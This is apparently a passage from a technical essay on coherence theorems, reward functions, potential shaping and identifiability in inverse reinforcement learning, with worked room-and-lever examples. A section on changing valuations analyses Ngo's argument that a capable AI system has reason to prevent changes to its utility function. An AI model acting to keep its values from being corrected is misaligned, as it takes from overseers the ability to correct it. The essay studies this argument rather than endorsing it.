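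A conflict returns when several people share one ranking. Suppose Ann could prevent Ben from killing two people by killing one herself. The rule forbids this, so "Ben kills two" must rank at least as high as "Ann kills one". Suppose also that Carla can choose which of these happens without killing anyone herself. If she chooses the one with fewer deaths, "Ann kills one" must rank at least as high as "Ben kills two". A shared ranking therefore has to treat the outcomes as equally good, although Ann and Carla each have a definite view about which to bring about.

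Some consequentialists respond by giving each person a separate ranking. Critics say this abandons the idea that made the theory attractive, that one may always do what is best, because "best relative to Ann" isn't the same as best. Another response keeps a single ranking but distinguishes outcomes by what the person choosing expects, so that Ann and Carla don't face the same pair of outcomes. This removes the conflict in the same way that recording the door did for the two prize rooms, and it also raises Broome's question about where to stop dividing outcomes.

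## Value along the way and changes of valuation

One way to make the route count is to record it in the final state. Another is to add incremental rewards along the way. Wentworth and Lorell set all such rewards to zero, and their theorem fails without that assumption.

### Paying for actions

Shah's function over histories gives an agent 1 point for each action its policy prescribes and 0 for any other. We can give the same points as incremental rewards. Each reward then depends only on the current state, the time and the action, not on earlier history. Any departure from the policy loses at least one point, so whichever policy we start with is the only optimal one.

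Rewards for actions can make any policy optimal even when we add a terminal valuation. If the best final state is worth w more than the worst, we can give a reward of w + 1 for each prescribed action. Departing from the policy then loses at least w + 1 in action rewards and gains at most w from the final state. Wentworth and Lorell use this argument to show that any policy is optimal for some non-trivial rewards if we can freely choose the rewards before the final one.

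The argument relies on assigning value to actions. Suppose that rooms have value at every time step but actions don't, and consider the agent that stays put in three fully connected rooms. As before, its last move from each room is optimal only if all three rooms have the same final value. With two moves left, its later prospects are then the same from every room, so staying put is optimal only if all three rooms also have the same value at the next step. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move. Value along the way therefore gives this agent no reason to stay put unless that value attaches to staying or moving.

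The rewards must also be allowed to change over time. Suppose an agent in a single room pulls the left lever on odd turns and the right lever on even turns. If each lever's reward is fixed over time, this policy is optimal only if the two rewards are equal, in which case every policy is optimal.

### Solving for the reward

In April 2024 Wentworth had made a related claim, that any table of values is correct for some short-term utility. His short-term utility could depend on the state, the time and the action, but the state and time are enough. Let u(S,t) be the value credited for being in state S at time t. The recursion becomes

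V[S,t] = u(S,t) + max V[S′,t+1],

and we can solve it for the reward, starting at the last step and working backwards:

u(S,t) = V[S,t] − max V[S′,t+1].

For example, we can make up the entries for one remaining move in the ring of three rooms, where the agent can stay or go to the next room.

| Room | Value at the last time | Made-up entry, one move left | Best value within reach | Reward that makes the entry correct |
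|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With rewards, every table is coherent, including one whose entries for one move left are 5, 0 and 3. Without rewards, those entries would have to be 2, 1 and 2.

This result covers tables. It doesn't extend to every policy when rewards attach only to states, as the agent that stays put shows. If rewards can also attach to actions, we can make any table correct and any policy uniquely optimal at the same time. We set the reward for each action to V[S,t] − V[S′,t+1], where S′ is the state it leads to, and subtract 1 if the policy doesn't prescribe that action. The prescribed action is then worth V[S,t], and every other action is worth 1 less.

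Some incremental rewards make no difference to behaviour. Suppose an agent values the final rooms A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. We could instead reward it for each move, giving 2 for going from C to A and 1 for going from C to B or from B to A, and subtracting the same amounts for the reverse moves. The rewards along any route add up to the value of the last room minus the value of the first, so the same policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues proved the general result in 1999. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates it with a runner training for a marathon. If she rewards herself for beating yesterday's time, she must also penalise herself for getting slower, or her best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up again for ever. The coherence theorem therefore still holds when incremental rewards cancel in this way, and an observer can't tell from behaviour whether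 the agent gets value only at the end or along the way.

### Stretches without reward

A commenter asked Wentworth whether the theorem would still hold if utility were the sum of a function of the state at an intermediate time and a function of the final state. Wentworth replied that the theorem extends to sparse rewards, but that the result is substantial only if there is plenty of "empty space" in which the incremental reward is zero.

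Suppose states have value only at an intermediate time τ and at the end. After τ, the agent faces the original problem. Before τ, it should steer towards the state with the highest sum of its own value at τ and the best final value obtainable from it. Since we can choose the values at τ freely, these sums can be any numbers. The theorem therefore applies separately to the stretches before and after τ, with the end of each stretch as its final time.

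In the ring of three rooms with two moves, there are 64 policies (two options at each of six decision points).

| What carries value | Only flat values fit | Strict fit |
|---|---|---|
| The final room | 16 (25%) | 12 (19%) |
| The room after each move, added up | 4 (6%) | 36 (56%) |
| The pair of rooms, recorded in the final state | 0 | 48 (75%) |
| Each action | 0 | 64 (100%) |

In the first row, the agent's last moves must follow one of the six strict orders. Its first move must also put it in a room from which its last move reaches the top room, wherever it starts. For any given order, two of the eight ways of making the first move do this, so 6 × 2 = 12 combinations pass. When the room after the first move has a value of its own, the first and last moves are tested separately. Each test can be passed in six ways, so 6 × 6 = 36 combinations pass.

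The third row uses the commenter's suggestion of copying the intermediate state into the final one. This allows more than a sum does, because the value of a pair of rooms needn't equal the sum of their separate values. Always staying put is one of the four policies that fail in the second row, but it passes in the third if we value ending in the room the agent was in after its first move.

### Electric fields

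Wentworth and Lorell compare rewards to electric charges. They say that someone who may place charges anywhere can produce any electric field, so no field can be ruled out. In a vacuum, where there are no charges, fields are much more restricted, and an observer can recognise an impossible field without knowing anything about the charges elsewhere.

The mathematics is close. A static electric field is the slope of a potential φ, and the charge density ρ at each point satisfies

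ρ = −ε₀∇²φ,

where ε₀ is a constant and ∇²φ measures how far the potential at a point differs from the average around it. Given any smooth potential, we can read off the charges that would produce it, just as Wentworth reads off the rewards from a table of values. Where there is no charge, ∇²φ = 0, which corresponds to the recursion without rewards.

But static charges can't produce a field that runs round in a closed loop, because the potential would have to keep falling and yet return to where it started. Rewards for actions have no such limit, since an agent can keep collecting them as it walks round the ring for ever. In this respect the comparison understates how much freedom incremental rewards give.

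If the vacuum equation fails somewhere, a physicist concludes that there is a charge there and can look for it by other means. But if an agent's choices in a supposedly empty stretch fit only the uniform valuation, an observer can't tell from its policy whether the agent cares about something in that stretch or isn't optimising.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that if an incoherent agent maximises anything, short-range objectives must dominate. This is true of the individual choices that conflict with its terminal valuation, but the short-range rewards can be tiny compared with the terminal values. In the ring of 101 rooms, suppose the final values fall from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.01 and the agent has one move left. A reward of 0.011 for moving makes it strictly optimal to move on from every room, although the only terminal valuation that fits that policy on its own is the uniform one.

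Another commenter objected to the suggestion that an agent either pursues a long-term goal coherently or is as uninteresting as a rock. Bob, for example, wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour. If being out of debt is worth 10 to him and each lie is worth −3, he will tell one lie to clear his debts, but not four. If the final state includes only whether Bob is in debt, these choices form a reversal, so he counts as incoherent under the theorem even though he has a long-term goal and often acts on it.

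### When the valuation changes

The recursion before the last step is the same for every V. A successful test therefore shows that some V fits, but not which one, or whether the agent will have the same V later.

Suppose an agent in the ring of three rooms makes one move a day, and its valuation changes overnight.

| Day | Values of A, B, C | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2, 1, 0 | A | B | A |
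| Tuesday | 0, 1, 2 | B | C | C |

Each day's choices have a strict fit when taken separately. Tuesday's choices reverse every comparison made on Monday, so the only single valuation of the rooms that fits both days is the uniform one.

The pooled result doesn't prove that the agent's valuation changed. Suppose another agent has always valued rooms A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0 on Monday evening and at 0, 1 and 2 on Tuesday evening, and maximises the sum. The most it can get on Tuesday is 1 if it starts in A and 2 if it starts in B or C, so the total values of choosing A, B and C on Monday are 5, 4 and 2. This agent makes the same six choices as the one whose valuation changes.

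The choice of final time also matters. Suppose an agent in the ring has two moves and values only the room where it ends, with A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. On its first move, it stays in A if it is there. From B it goes to C, the only way to A. From C it can go to A at once or wait a turn, and suppose it waits. An observer who treats the room after the first move as final will find a strict fit that ranks C first, A second and B last, although C is the room where the agent least wants to end. This ranking reflects the rooms' value as a means of reaching the final room.

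Judging too early can also make a coherent agent look incoherent. In the fully connected rooms, suppose an agent stays put until its last move and then goes to A. If an observer judges it at the end, its policy has a strict fit with A on top, but if the observer judges it one move earlier, only the uniform valuation fits. An observer may also judge too late, because an agent that cares only about the state at time T can do anything afterwards.

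### Does coherence require a constant valuation?

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. People sometimes have reasons to change what they value, and sometimes blackmail or brain damage forces a change. Ordinary events can change preferences too. Ngo mentions someone who cares less about further prizes after winning $1,000,000, though a fixed utility function over total wealth would explain this change. A lemma in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise treats each period separately, deriving a utility function for it from the agent's preferences in that period.

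Whether a change of valuation wastes the agent's money depends on which time each valuation concerns. Suppose the rooms are fully connected and each move costs a penny. An agent that starts in C prefers A on Monday and C on Tuesday, so it moves to A and then back to C. If both valuations concern Tuesday evening, the agent has wasted twopence according to either one, because it could have ended up in C for nothing by staying there. If Monday's valuation concerns Monday evening, the twopence bought the agent the room it wanted on both days.

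In the wasteful case, the agent on Monday has a reason to prevent the change. Ngo concedes this, and thinks that the better an agent can carry out its utility function, the more it will value keeping that function. An agent with no power loses nothing if its utility function changes, while an agent that can arrange the world perfectly can't gain from any change and would lose from many. For the cases in between, suppose an agent values A at 2 and C at 0, has probability p of controlling which of them it ends in, and otherwise ends up somewhere that doesn't depend on its valuation. By its present valuation, it would expect to lose 2p if it came to prefer C.

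He therefore accepts that beyond some high level of intelligence, an AI system's utility function is unlikely to change enough for a human observer to notice. But the calculation assumes that the agent's valuation affects the world only through its own choices. If someone offers to put the agent in A for good on condition that it comes to prefer C, the change is better by its present valuation. A perfectly powerful agent would never need such an offer, but a very capable one might. The concession also describes what an agent has reason to do given that it already judges its future by V, so it doesn't show that coherence requires the valuation to stay constant.

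### Which preferences rewards can express

Rewards for actions can fit any single policy. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward, have studied whether they can also express any preference. This work concerns the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The rewards in this research usually depend on the state and action but not on the date or the past, and are called Markov rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ.

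Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that walks along a cliff for ever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. It assigns these utilities to its plans:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
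| From the high path, wait one step, then jump down twice | 60 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, wait one step, then jump down | 70 |

Nothing here looks irrational, but no Markov reward with a fixed discount factor below 1 produces these numbers. Waiting one step on the high path turns a plan worth 70 into one worth 60, so the reward for that step must be 60 − 70γ. On the middle path, it must be 70 − 80γ. A reward repeated for ever is worth the reward divided by 1 − γ, so the difference between staying on the middle path and staying on the high path is

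((70 − 80γ) − (60 − 70γ)) / (1 − γ) = 10.

The middle path comes out 10 better for every discount factor γ, but the agent considers it 50 worse. Pitis shows that the agent's utilities satisfy seven axioms of rational planning, and that rewards can represent these utilities if the discount factor may vary with the state and action. On the high path, for example, a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5 give a utility of 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

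The difficulty disappears if we ask only about optimal behaviour. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward makes the agent's best policy optimal and gives it the right value. In the deterministic case, this reward is the best utility obtainable after taking an action, minus γ times the best utility obtainable from the next state. This is Wentworth's subtraction with a discount. The reward can misrank only plans that aren't optimal. The agent on the cliff jumps down to the low path as soon as it can, so an observer would never learn how it compares staying on each of the other two paths.

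Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent through rewards. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of courses of events. For each kind, they found an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. If both of these policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so taking the same action everywhere is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward on a grid can make all four policies of always moving in one direction optimal and every other policy worse. In another example, only one policy is acceptable, but a second policy differs from it only in a state that the agent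 never reaches. The two policies have the same value from the start state, so no reward can separate them.

Such examples are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike. An efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward for a given set or shows that none exists.

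These results don't limit the earlier argument about rewarding actions, which concerns one policy at a time. For example, an agent that always moves left is optimal if each move left earns a reward of 1. But rewards can't make four such policies equally good while ranking every mixture of them lower. Someone who observes a single deterministic policy therefore gains no new test of coherence from these results, though a designer learns that some instructions can't be expressed as rewards.

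A year later, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) gave the exact conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They prove that a Markov reward with a variable discount factor represents preferences over gambles on histories exactly when those preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and one more. Under the extra axiom, adding the same first step to two different courses of events must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the two courses. The task of taking different actions in the two states breaks this axiom. Whichever action the agent takes first, it should then prefer the other, so the first step can reverse a preference, which multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 cannot do.

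According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), rewards with several dimensions can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which the agent needs two numbers rather than one, with the second only breaking ties in the first. A driver who wouldn't accept even a tiny increase in risk to arrive sooner has preferences of this form. Abel and Ho list several ways of stating goals that can express more than Markov rewards, including limits on other quantities and logical formulas about the order of events. They also informally restate the 2021 result as holding in every finite environment, which is too strong. An environment with one state and one action has only one policy, and any reward expresses the task of following it.

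## From one environment to several

The results so far concern an agent in one environment. But people who attribute a utility function to an agent usually expect it to hold in other environments too, for example after someone locks a door, which changes the possible moves but not the rooms. An agent may be coherent in each of these environments even though no single non-uniform valuation fits them all. Even a valuation that fits every environment observed so far may fail to predict what the agent does in the next one.

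### Coherent in each, incoherent together

An agent with one move left stands in a hall with doors to rooms A, B and C, and must enter one of the rooms. On each of three days, someone locks a different door.

| Locked room | Agent can enter | Agent enters | Condition on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A or B | A | V(A) ≥ V(B) |
| A | B or C | B | V(B) ≥ V(C) |
| B | C or A | C | V(C) ≥ V(A) |

Each day's choice has a strict fit on its own, because we can give 1 to the room the agent enters and 0 to the other. Together, the three conditions form a cycle, so only the uniform valuation, which gives all three rooms the same value, fits. Staying put in the ring of three rooms gives the same cycle, with starting rooms in place of days. Maurice's choices between home, Rome and mountaineering also give this cycle.

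To test several environments at once, we draw their arrows on one diagram of the final states and apply the repaired theorem to it. Some non-uniform valuation fits in every environment if and only if the pooled arrows do not connect every final state to every other in both directions. A single valuation fits strictly in every environment if and only if the pooled arrows contain no cycle. The earlier proof still works because it doesn't depend on which environment each inequality came from. A new environment can add arrows but can't remove any, so observing more environments can overturn a finding of coherence but never a finding of incoherence.

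A less severe conflict arises if the agent enters A when C is locked but enters B when all three doors are open. The first choice requires V(A) ≥ V(B), and the second requires V(B) ≥ V(A) and V(B) ≥ V(C). A and B must therefore be equally good, but C can be worse, so V(A) = V(B) = 1 and V(C) = 0 fit both environments. The pooled policy is coherent but has no strict fit, although the agent's choice in each environment has one. There would be no conflict if the agent had entered C when all three doors were open.

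We can count how often such conflicts occur among all possible choices.

| Environments pooled | Policies | Only the uniform valuation fits | In between | Strict fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One door locked (one environment) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 (100%) |
| Each door locked in turn (three) | 8 | 2 (25%) | 0 | 6 (75%) |
| Each door locked in turn, then all open (four) | 24 | 12 (50%) | 6 (25%) | 6 (25%) |

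In six of the 12 incoherent policies in the last row, the agent's pairwise choices form a cycle. In the other six, its pairwise choices rank the rooms consistently, but it enters the lowest-ranked room when all three are open. In the policies in between, it enters the middle-ranked room instead. So an agent whose choices we pick at random has an even chance of failing the test when we pool all four environments, although it could not fail in any single one.

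Pooling treats "in room A" as the same final state whichever door was locked. If the final state also includes the locks, no final state belongs to two environments, so we can always combine the valuations that fit each environment into one. An agent can therefore fail the pooled test only if the observer has decided that the locks don't matter. An agent that fails may care about the locks, or its valuation may have changed from one day to the next, and the pooled arrows are the same in either case.

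### Predicting the next choice

The values 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit an agent that always goes to A in the three fully connected rooms, and so do 2, 0 and 1. If someone closes the way to A, the first valuation predicts that the agent will go to B, and the second that it will go to C.

If we allow ties, we can predict even less. The values 1, 0 and 0 also fit, and they allow the agent to choose either of the other two final states once A is closed. So we assume that the agent has a fixed valuation with no ties and maximises it in every environment. The observed arrows then determine a new choice exactly when one of the options has a path of arrows to each of the others. These paths may pass through final states that are not on the new menu.

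If one option on the menu has paths to all the others, it is the best, because values fall along every arrow. Suppose instead that no option does. If we trace paths backwards from any option to others on the menu for as long as possible, we end at an option that no other option on the menu has a path to. If every search ended at the same option, that option would have paths to all the others, so there must be at least two such endpoints. We can place either of them, along with everything that has a path to it, above all the remaining final states. No arrow points from the lower group to the upper, so some valuation consistent with the observations ranks this option first on the menu. The same is true of the other endpoint, so the observations don't determine the choice.

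We can therefore predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment only if watching it there would add nothing to what we know about its ranking. We learn most from environments where we can't yet predict what the agent will do.

Environments with small menus can reveal a lot about an agent's preferences. In the ring of three rooms with one move left, each of the six policies with a strict fit is compatible with only one order of the rooms, so the policy predicts every choice among those rooms in any other environment. In the fully connected rooms, an agent with a strict valuation always goes to its favourite, so its choices never show which room it likes second best. The observer can learn the full order by closing the favourite, then the next favourite, and so on. With ten fully connected rooms, this takes nine environments, including the one in which every room is open.

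### Inferring rewards from behaviour

People who use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's rewards often want to predict its behaviour under new conditions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades. Past trading alone doesn't show how investors would respond to the tax, because that depends on their preferences. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* relates the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules change when a government changes its policy, so patterns in past behaviour may not hold afterwards.

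Most of this research assumes that the agent collects rewards at every step for ever, with a discount factor γ below 1, and that actions may have random results. Deterministic environments are a special case. The basic theorem, which Ng and Russell proved in 2000, describes all the rewards that fit a policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state in which the agent arrives. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

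(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards, and I is the identity matrix. P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the discounted total reward for arriving in each state and following the policy from then on. The condition therefore means that taking action a once and then returning to the policy is never better than following the policy throughout.

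If every reward is the same number, the left-hand side is zero, so the condition holds for any policy. Constant rewards correspond to the uniform valuation, and Amin and Singh point out that no number of further experiments can exclude them. An agent with no preferences may act exactly like one that has them. A method guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would therefore have to misidentify some agents that do have preferences, so Amin and Singh require a method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

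For the agent that stays put in the three fully connected rooms, the condition requires R(A), R(B) and R(C) to be equal, as expected.

### Rewards that change nothing, and then something

The earlier example of rewarding moves between rooms without changing the optimal policies was a case of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 and which works whatever the dynamics of the environment. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and for a move from state s to state s′ by action a, replace the reward R with

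R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every term except the first cancels. The altered reward therefore changes the total by the same amount for every route from a given start.

This holds in every environment as long as the addition depends on where the agent actually arrives. Many researchers write the reward as a function of only the state and action, which is enough in a single environment because these determine the next state or its probabilities. But if the environment changes, the addition is still based on where each action used to lead, and can mislead us.

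Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, each with a left button that takes the agent to A and a right button that takes it to B. The agent earns 1 for each press in B and nothing for a press in A, and γ is ½, so it always presses the right button. Now suppose we shape the reward with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2.

| Room and button | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0 |
| A, right | 0 | 0 + ½ × 2 − 0 = 1 |
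| B, left | 1 | 1 + ½ × 0 − 2 = −1 |
| B, right | 1 | 1 + ½ × 2 − 2 = 0 |

Always pressing the right button is still the only optimal policy, so we couldn't tell the two rewards apart by watching an optimal agent in this environment. Then an electrician swaps the wires, so left leads to B and right leads to A. Under the original reward, the agent should now always press left and stay in B. Under the shaped reward, it should keep pressing right, which earns 1 each time in A. If we had inferred the shaped reward and trained a new agent on it, that agent would settle in the room the first agent avoids. We could have discovered the mistake by watching the first agent after the rewiring.

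### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh let the observer choose which environments to try. Their agents always act optimally, with no randomness that would reveal more about their rewards. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about those rewards. In the first, two sets of rewards produce the same optimal policies in every possible environment. This happens exactly when one set is the other multiplied by a positive number, perhaps with a constant added. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh treat such rewards as the same incentives in different units. In the second, the rewards produce the same optimal policies only in the environments tried so far, and more experiments can distinguish them.

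In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square y, but less, and pass through y when that doesn't lengthen the journey. After the observer moves some walls, the agent's route shows that it does value y. In another maze, it goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven.

This last choice also puts a lower bound on y's reward relative to x's. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, no other square has any value, and the agent stays for good in the square it chooses. Then choosing y means that 0.8⁴ × R(y) ≥ 0.8¹¹ × R(x), so y's reward is at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x's. Choices based on a terminal valuation in a deterministic environment never provide this kind of information, because they depend only on how the valuation ranks the outcomes.

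If the observer can arrange any moves she likes, she can pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to the other. She can test all the pairs in one environment, which halves the number of candidates for the best state, so she needs six environments to find the best of 64 states. She can find the worst state in the same way, then measure the utilities of the others by offering gambles between the best and the worst.

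An observer usually has less control than this. Amin and Singh therefore propose choosing, from the available environments, the one that would exclude the most candidate rewards in the worst case. They prove that this rule can exclude nearly as many candidates as the best possible plan, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments. In their simulations, the agent moved in mazes of 100 squares, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 elsewhere. With only one maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5 on average.

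Earlier studies with several environments mostly aimed to copy the agent's behaviour in those same environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the sequel to Amin and Singh's work, aimed to generalise to new tasks.

### Agents that choose partly at random

Most of the later results instead assume an entropy-regularised agent, which earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. If such an agent has one move left, the probability that it enters a room with final value V is proportional to exp(V/λ), where λ sets the size of the bonus.

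This agent reveals much more than one that always takes the best option. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent in the hall enters A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Then

V(A) − V(B) = ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25 and V(B) − V(C) = ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69.

The observer learns that B is better than C, and by how much, even though A was always available. She can predict that if someone locks A, the agent will enter B two-thirds of the time.

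The uniform valuation also loses its special status, because it fits only an entropy-regularised agent that enters all three rooms equally often. But an entropy-regularised agent takes every action with nonzero probability, so no deterministic policy can be optimal for it. None of the policies in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem therefore comes from such an agent, and results about these agents don't apply to those policies.

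The extra information also depends on the exact form of the randomness. Suppose an agent prefers room A to B and B to C, but one time in five it enters B or C by mistake, each equally often. It then enters A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. An observer who took it for an entropy-regularised agent would wrongly conclude that it values B and C equally.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about people who compare two courses of events. If their mistakes follow this exponential pattern, we can infer the size of the differences in reward from their comparisons, and not just the order, which is all that perfect comparisons would give us. Many other kinds of noise don't have this property. The paper adds that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or random in the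 assumed way.

### What two environments identify

Even an entropy-regularised agent leaves the reward partly open if we see it in only one environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that the rewards that fit its policy π are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′, the sum runs over all next states, and v can be any function of the state. Apart from the logarithm and the discount, this is Wentworth's method of solving for the reward from a made-up table of values.

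With three rooms and three actions, there are nine rewards to find. The policy gives six independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each room must add up to 1. That leaves three numbers free, one for each room, and this freedom is potential shaping, calculated for that one environment.

A second environment with the same reward can remove this freedom. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when it does not. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same altered reward, no observation in either environment will distinguish the altered reward from the true one.

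We can check this for the two rooms with buttons, before and after the rewiring. Suppose one potential gives the same additions in the first environment as another gives in the second. Let d be the first potential's value in B minus its value in A, and let e be the same difference for the second potential.

- If we keep the button fixed and compare B with A, the addition falls by d in the first environment and by e in the second, so d = e.
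- If we keep the room fixed and compare the right button with the left, the addition rises by γd in the first environment and falls by γe in the second, so d = −e.

Both differences must be zero, so the reward can change only by an added constant. If we observed an entropy-regularised agent in both environments, we could therefore determine its reward up to that constant.

The same two environments reveal much less about an agent that always acts optimally. The agent presses the right button before the rewiring and the left button afterwards. This behaviour fits a reward of 100 for each press in B as well as it fits a reward of 1. It equally fits a reward of 1 for each press in B with an extra 0.1 for pressing the left button in either room.

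Rolland and colleagues turn the condition for entropy-regularised agents into a computable test. With S states and two environments, there are 2S unknowns, one for each state in each environment. The two policies give linear equations for these unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the equations have rank 2S − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom. For the rooms with buttons, the rank is three. Rolland and colleagues also generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35 in every one, so the reward was always identifiable up to a constant.

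But no number of environments is enough if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Suppose the state includes the weather. A bonus of 5 for every rainy day adds the same expected amount to every course of action, so it never affects a choice, even if some environments are wetter than others. This resembles the two islands with no boat between them, where we could add any amount to all the values on one island.

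Such a bonus doesn't matter for prediction either. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two environments is enough to predict its policy in a third if and only if observing it in the third would not narrow down the reward further. This condition has the same form as the one for predicting choices from arrows, although it concerns a different kind of agent.

Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent about. After four agents had acted under different wind patterns, watching more agents gave no further information. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it led to the right policy under a new wind pattern. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, observing the firm in two environments was again not enough to identify the reward, but it was enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third, where productivity was far more volatile. When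 they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, capital and investment, they could identify the weights exactly.

Skalse and colleagues get less encouraging results because they let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. In the example of the two rooms with buttons, pressing left never leads to B before the rewiring, so the first environment contains no evidence about the reward for getting there that way. The rewiring changes where every button in every room leads, so the agent's earlier behaviour is compatible with any rewards in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's results differ between two environments, we can't infer anything about its expected reward in the second from behaviour in the first, even if we know an entropy-regularised agent's policy exactly.

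A terminal valuation avoids this problem because a final state has the same value however the agent reached it. The restriction to world states, which gave the coherence theorem its content, therefore also helps in moving from one environment to another. It isn't always enough, because if an agent always goes to A, its behaviour doesn't show how it ranks B and C.

### Rewards that nearly fit

The rank test assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. In practice, she has limited observations and can find only a reward for which the agents are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can be the exact opposite of the true one.

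Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent is rewarded for being in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. For any β above zero, the two environments pass the rank test. But since the agent's actions hardly affect the next state, its behaviour is also nearly optimal for a reward that penalises being in state 1. In a third environment, where the agent can remain in state 1, a policy based on this wrong reward performs badly because the reward favours leaving.

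The ring of 101 rooms had a similar problem, because a valuation far from uniform came within 0.01 of fitting a policy that only the uniform valuation fits exactly. In both cases the agent would lose little by acting differently, so tolerating a small error allows valuations that are very wrong.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle that measures how differently the two environments respond to the agent's actions. If the angle is θ and the agents are within ε of optimal for the inferred reward, then in any new environment a policy based on that reward falls short by at most a constant times

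ε / sin²(θ/2).

When θ is small, the denominator is close to zero, so the guarantee is almost worthless. The paper also proves that a reward inferred from a single environment transfers to sufficiently similar ones. In its simulations, two agents crossed a grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred rewards then worked better both under a south wind and in a calm grid with the actions rearranged.

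The constant in the guarantee depends on how random the agents are, and for the usual entropy bonus it grows exponentially as the bonus shrinks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for agents without any such bonus, unless one restricts the possible rewards. The coherence theorem is about deterministic agents, so it covers the agents whose behaviour in other environments is hardest to predict.

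### Inferring the environment instead of the goal

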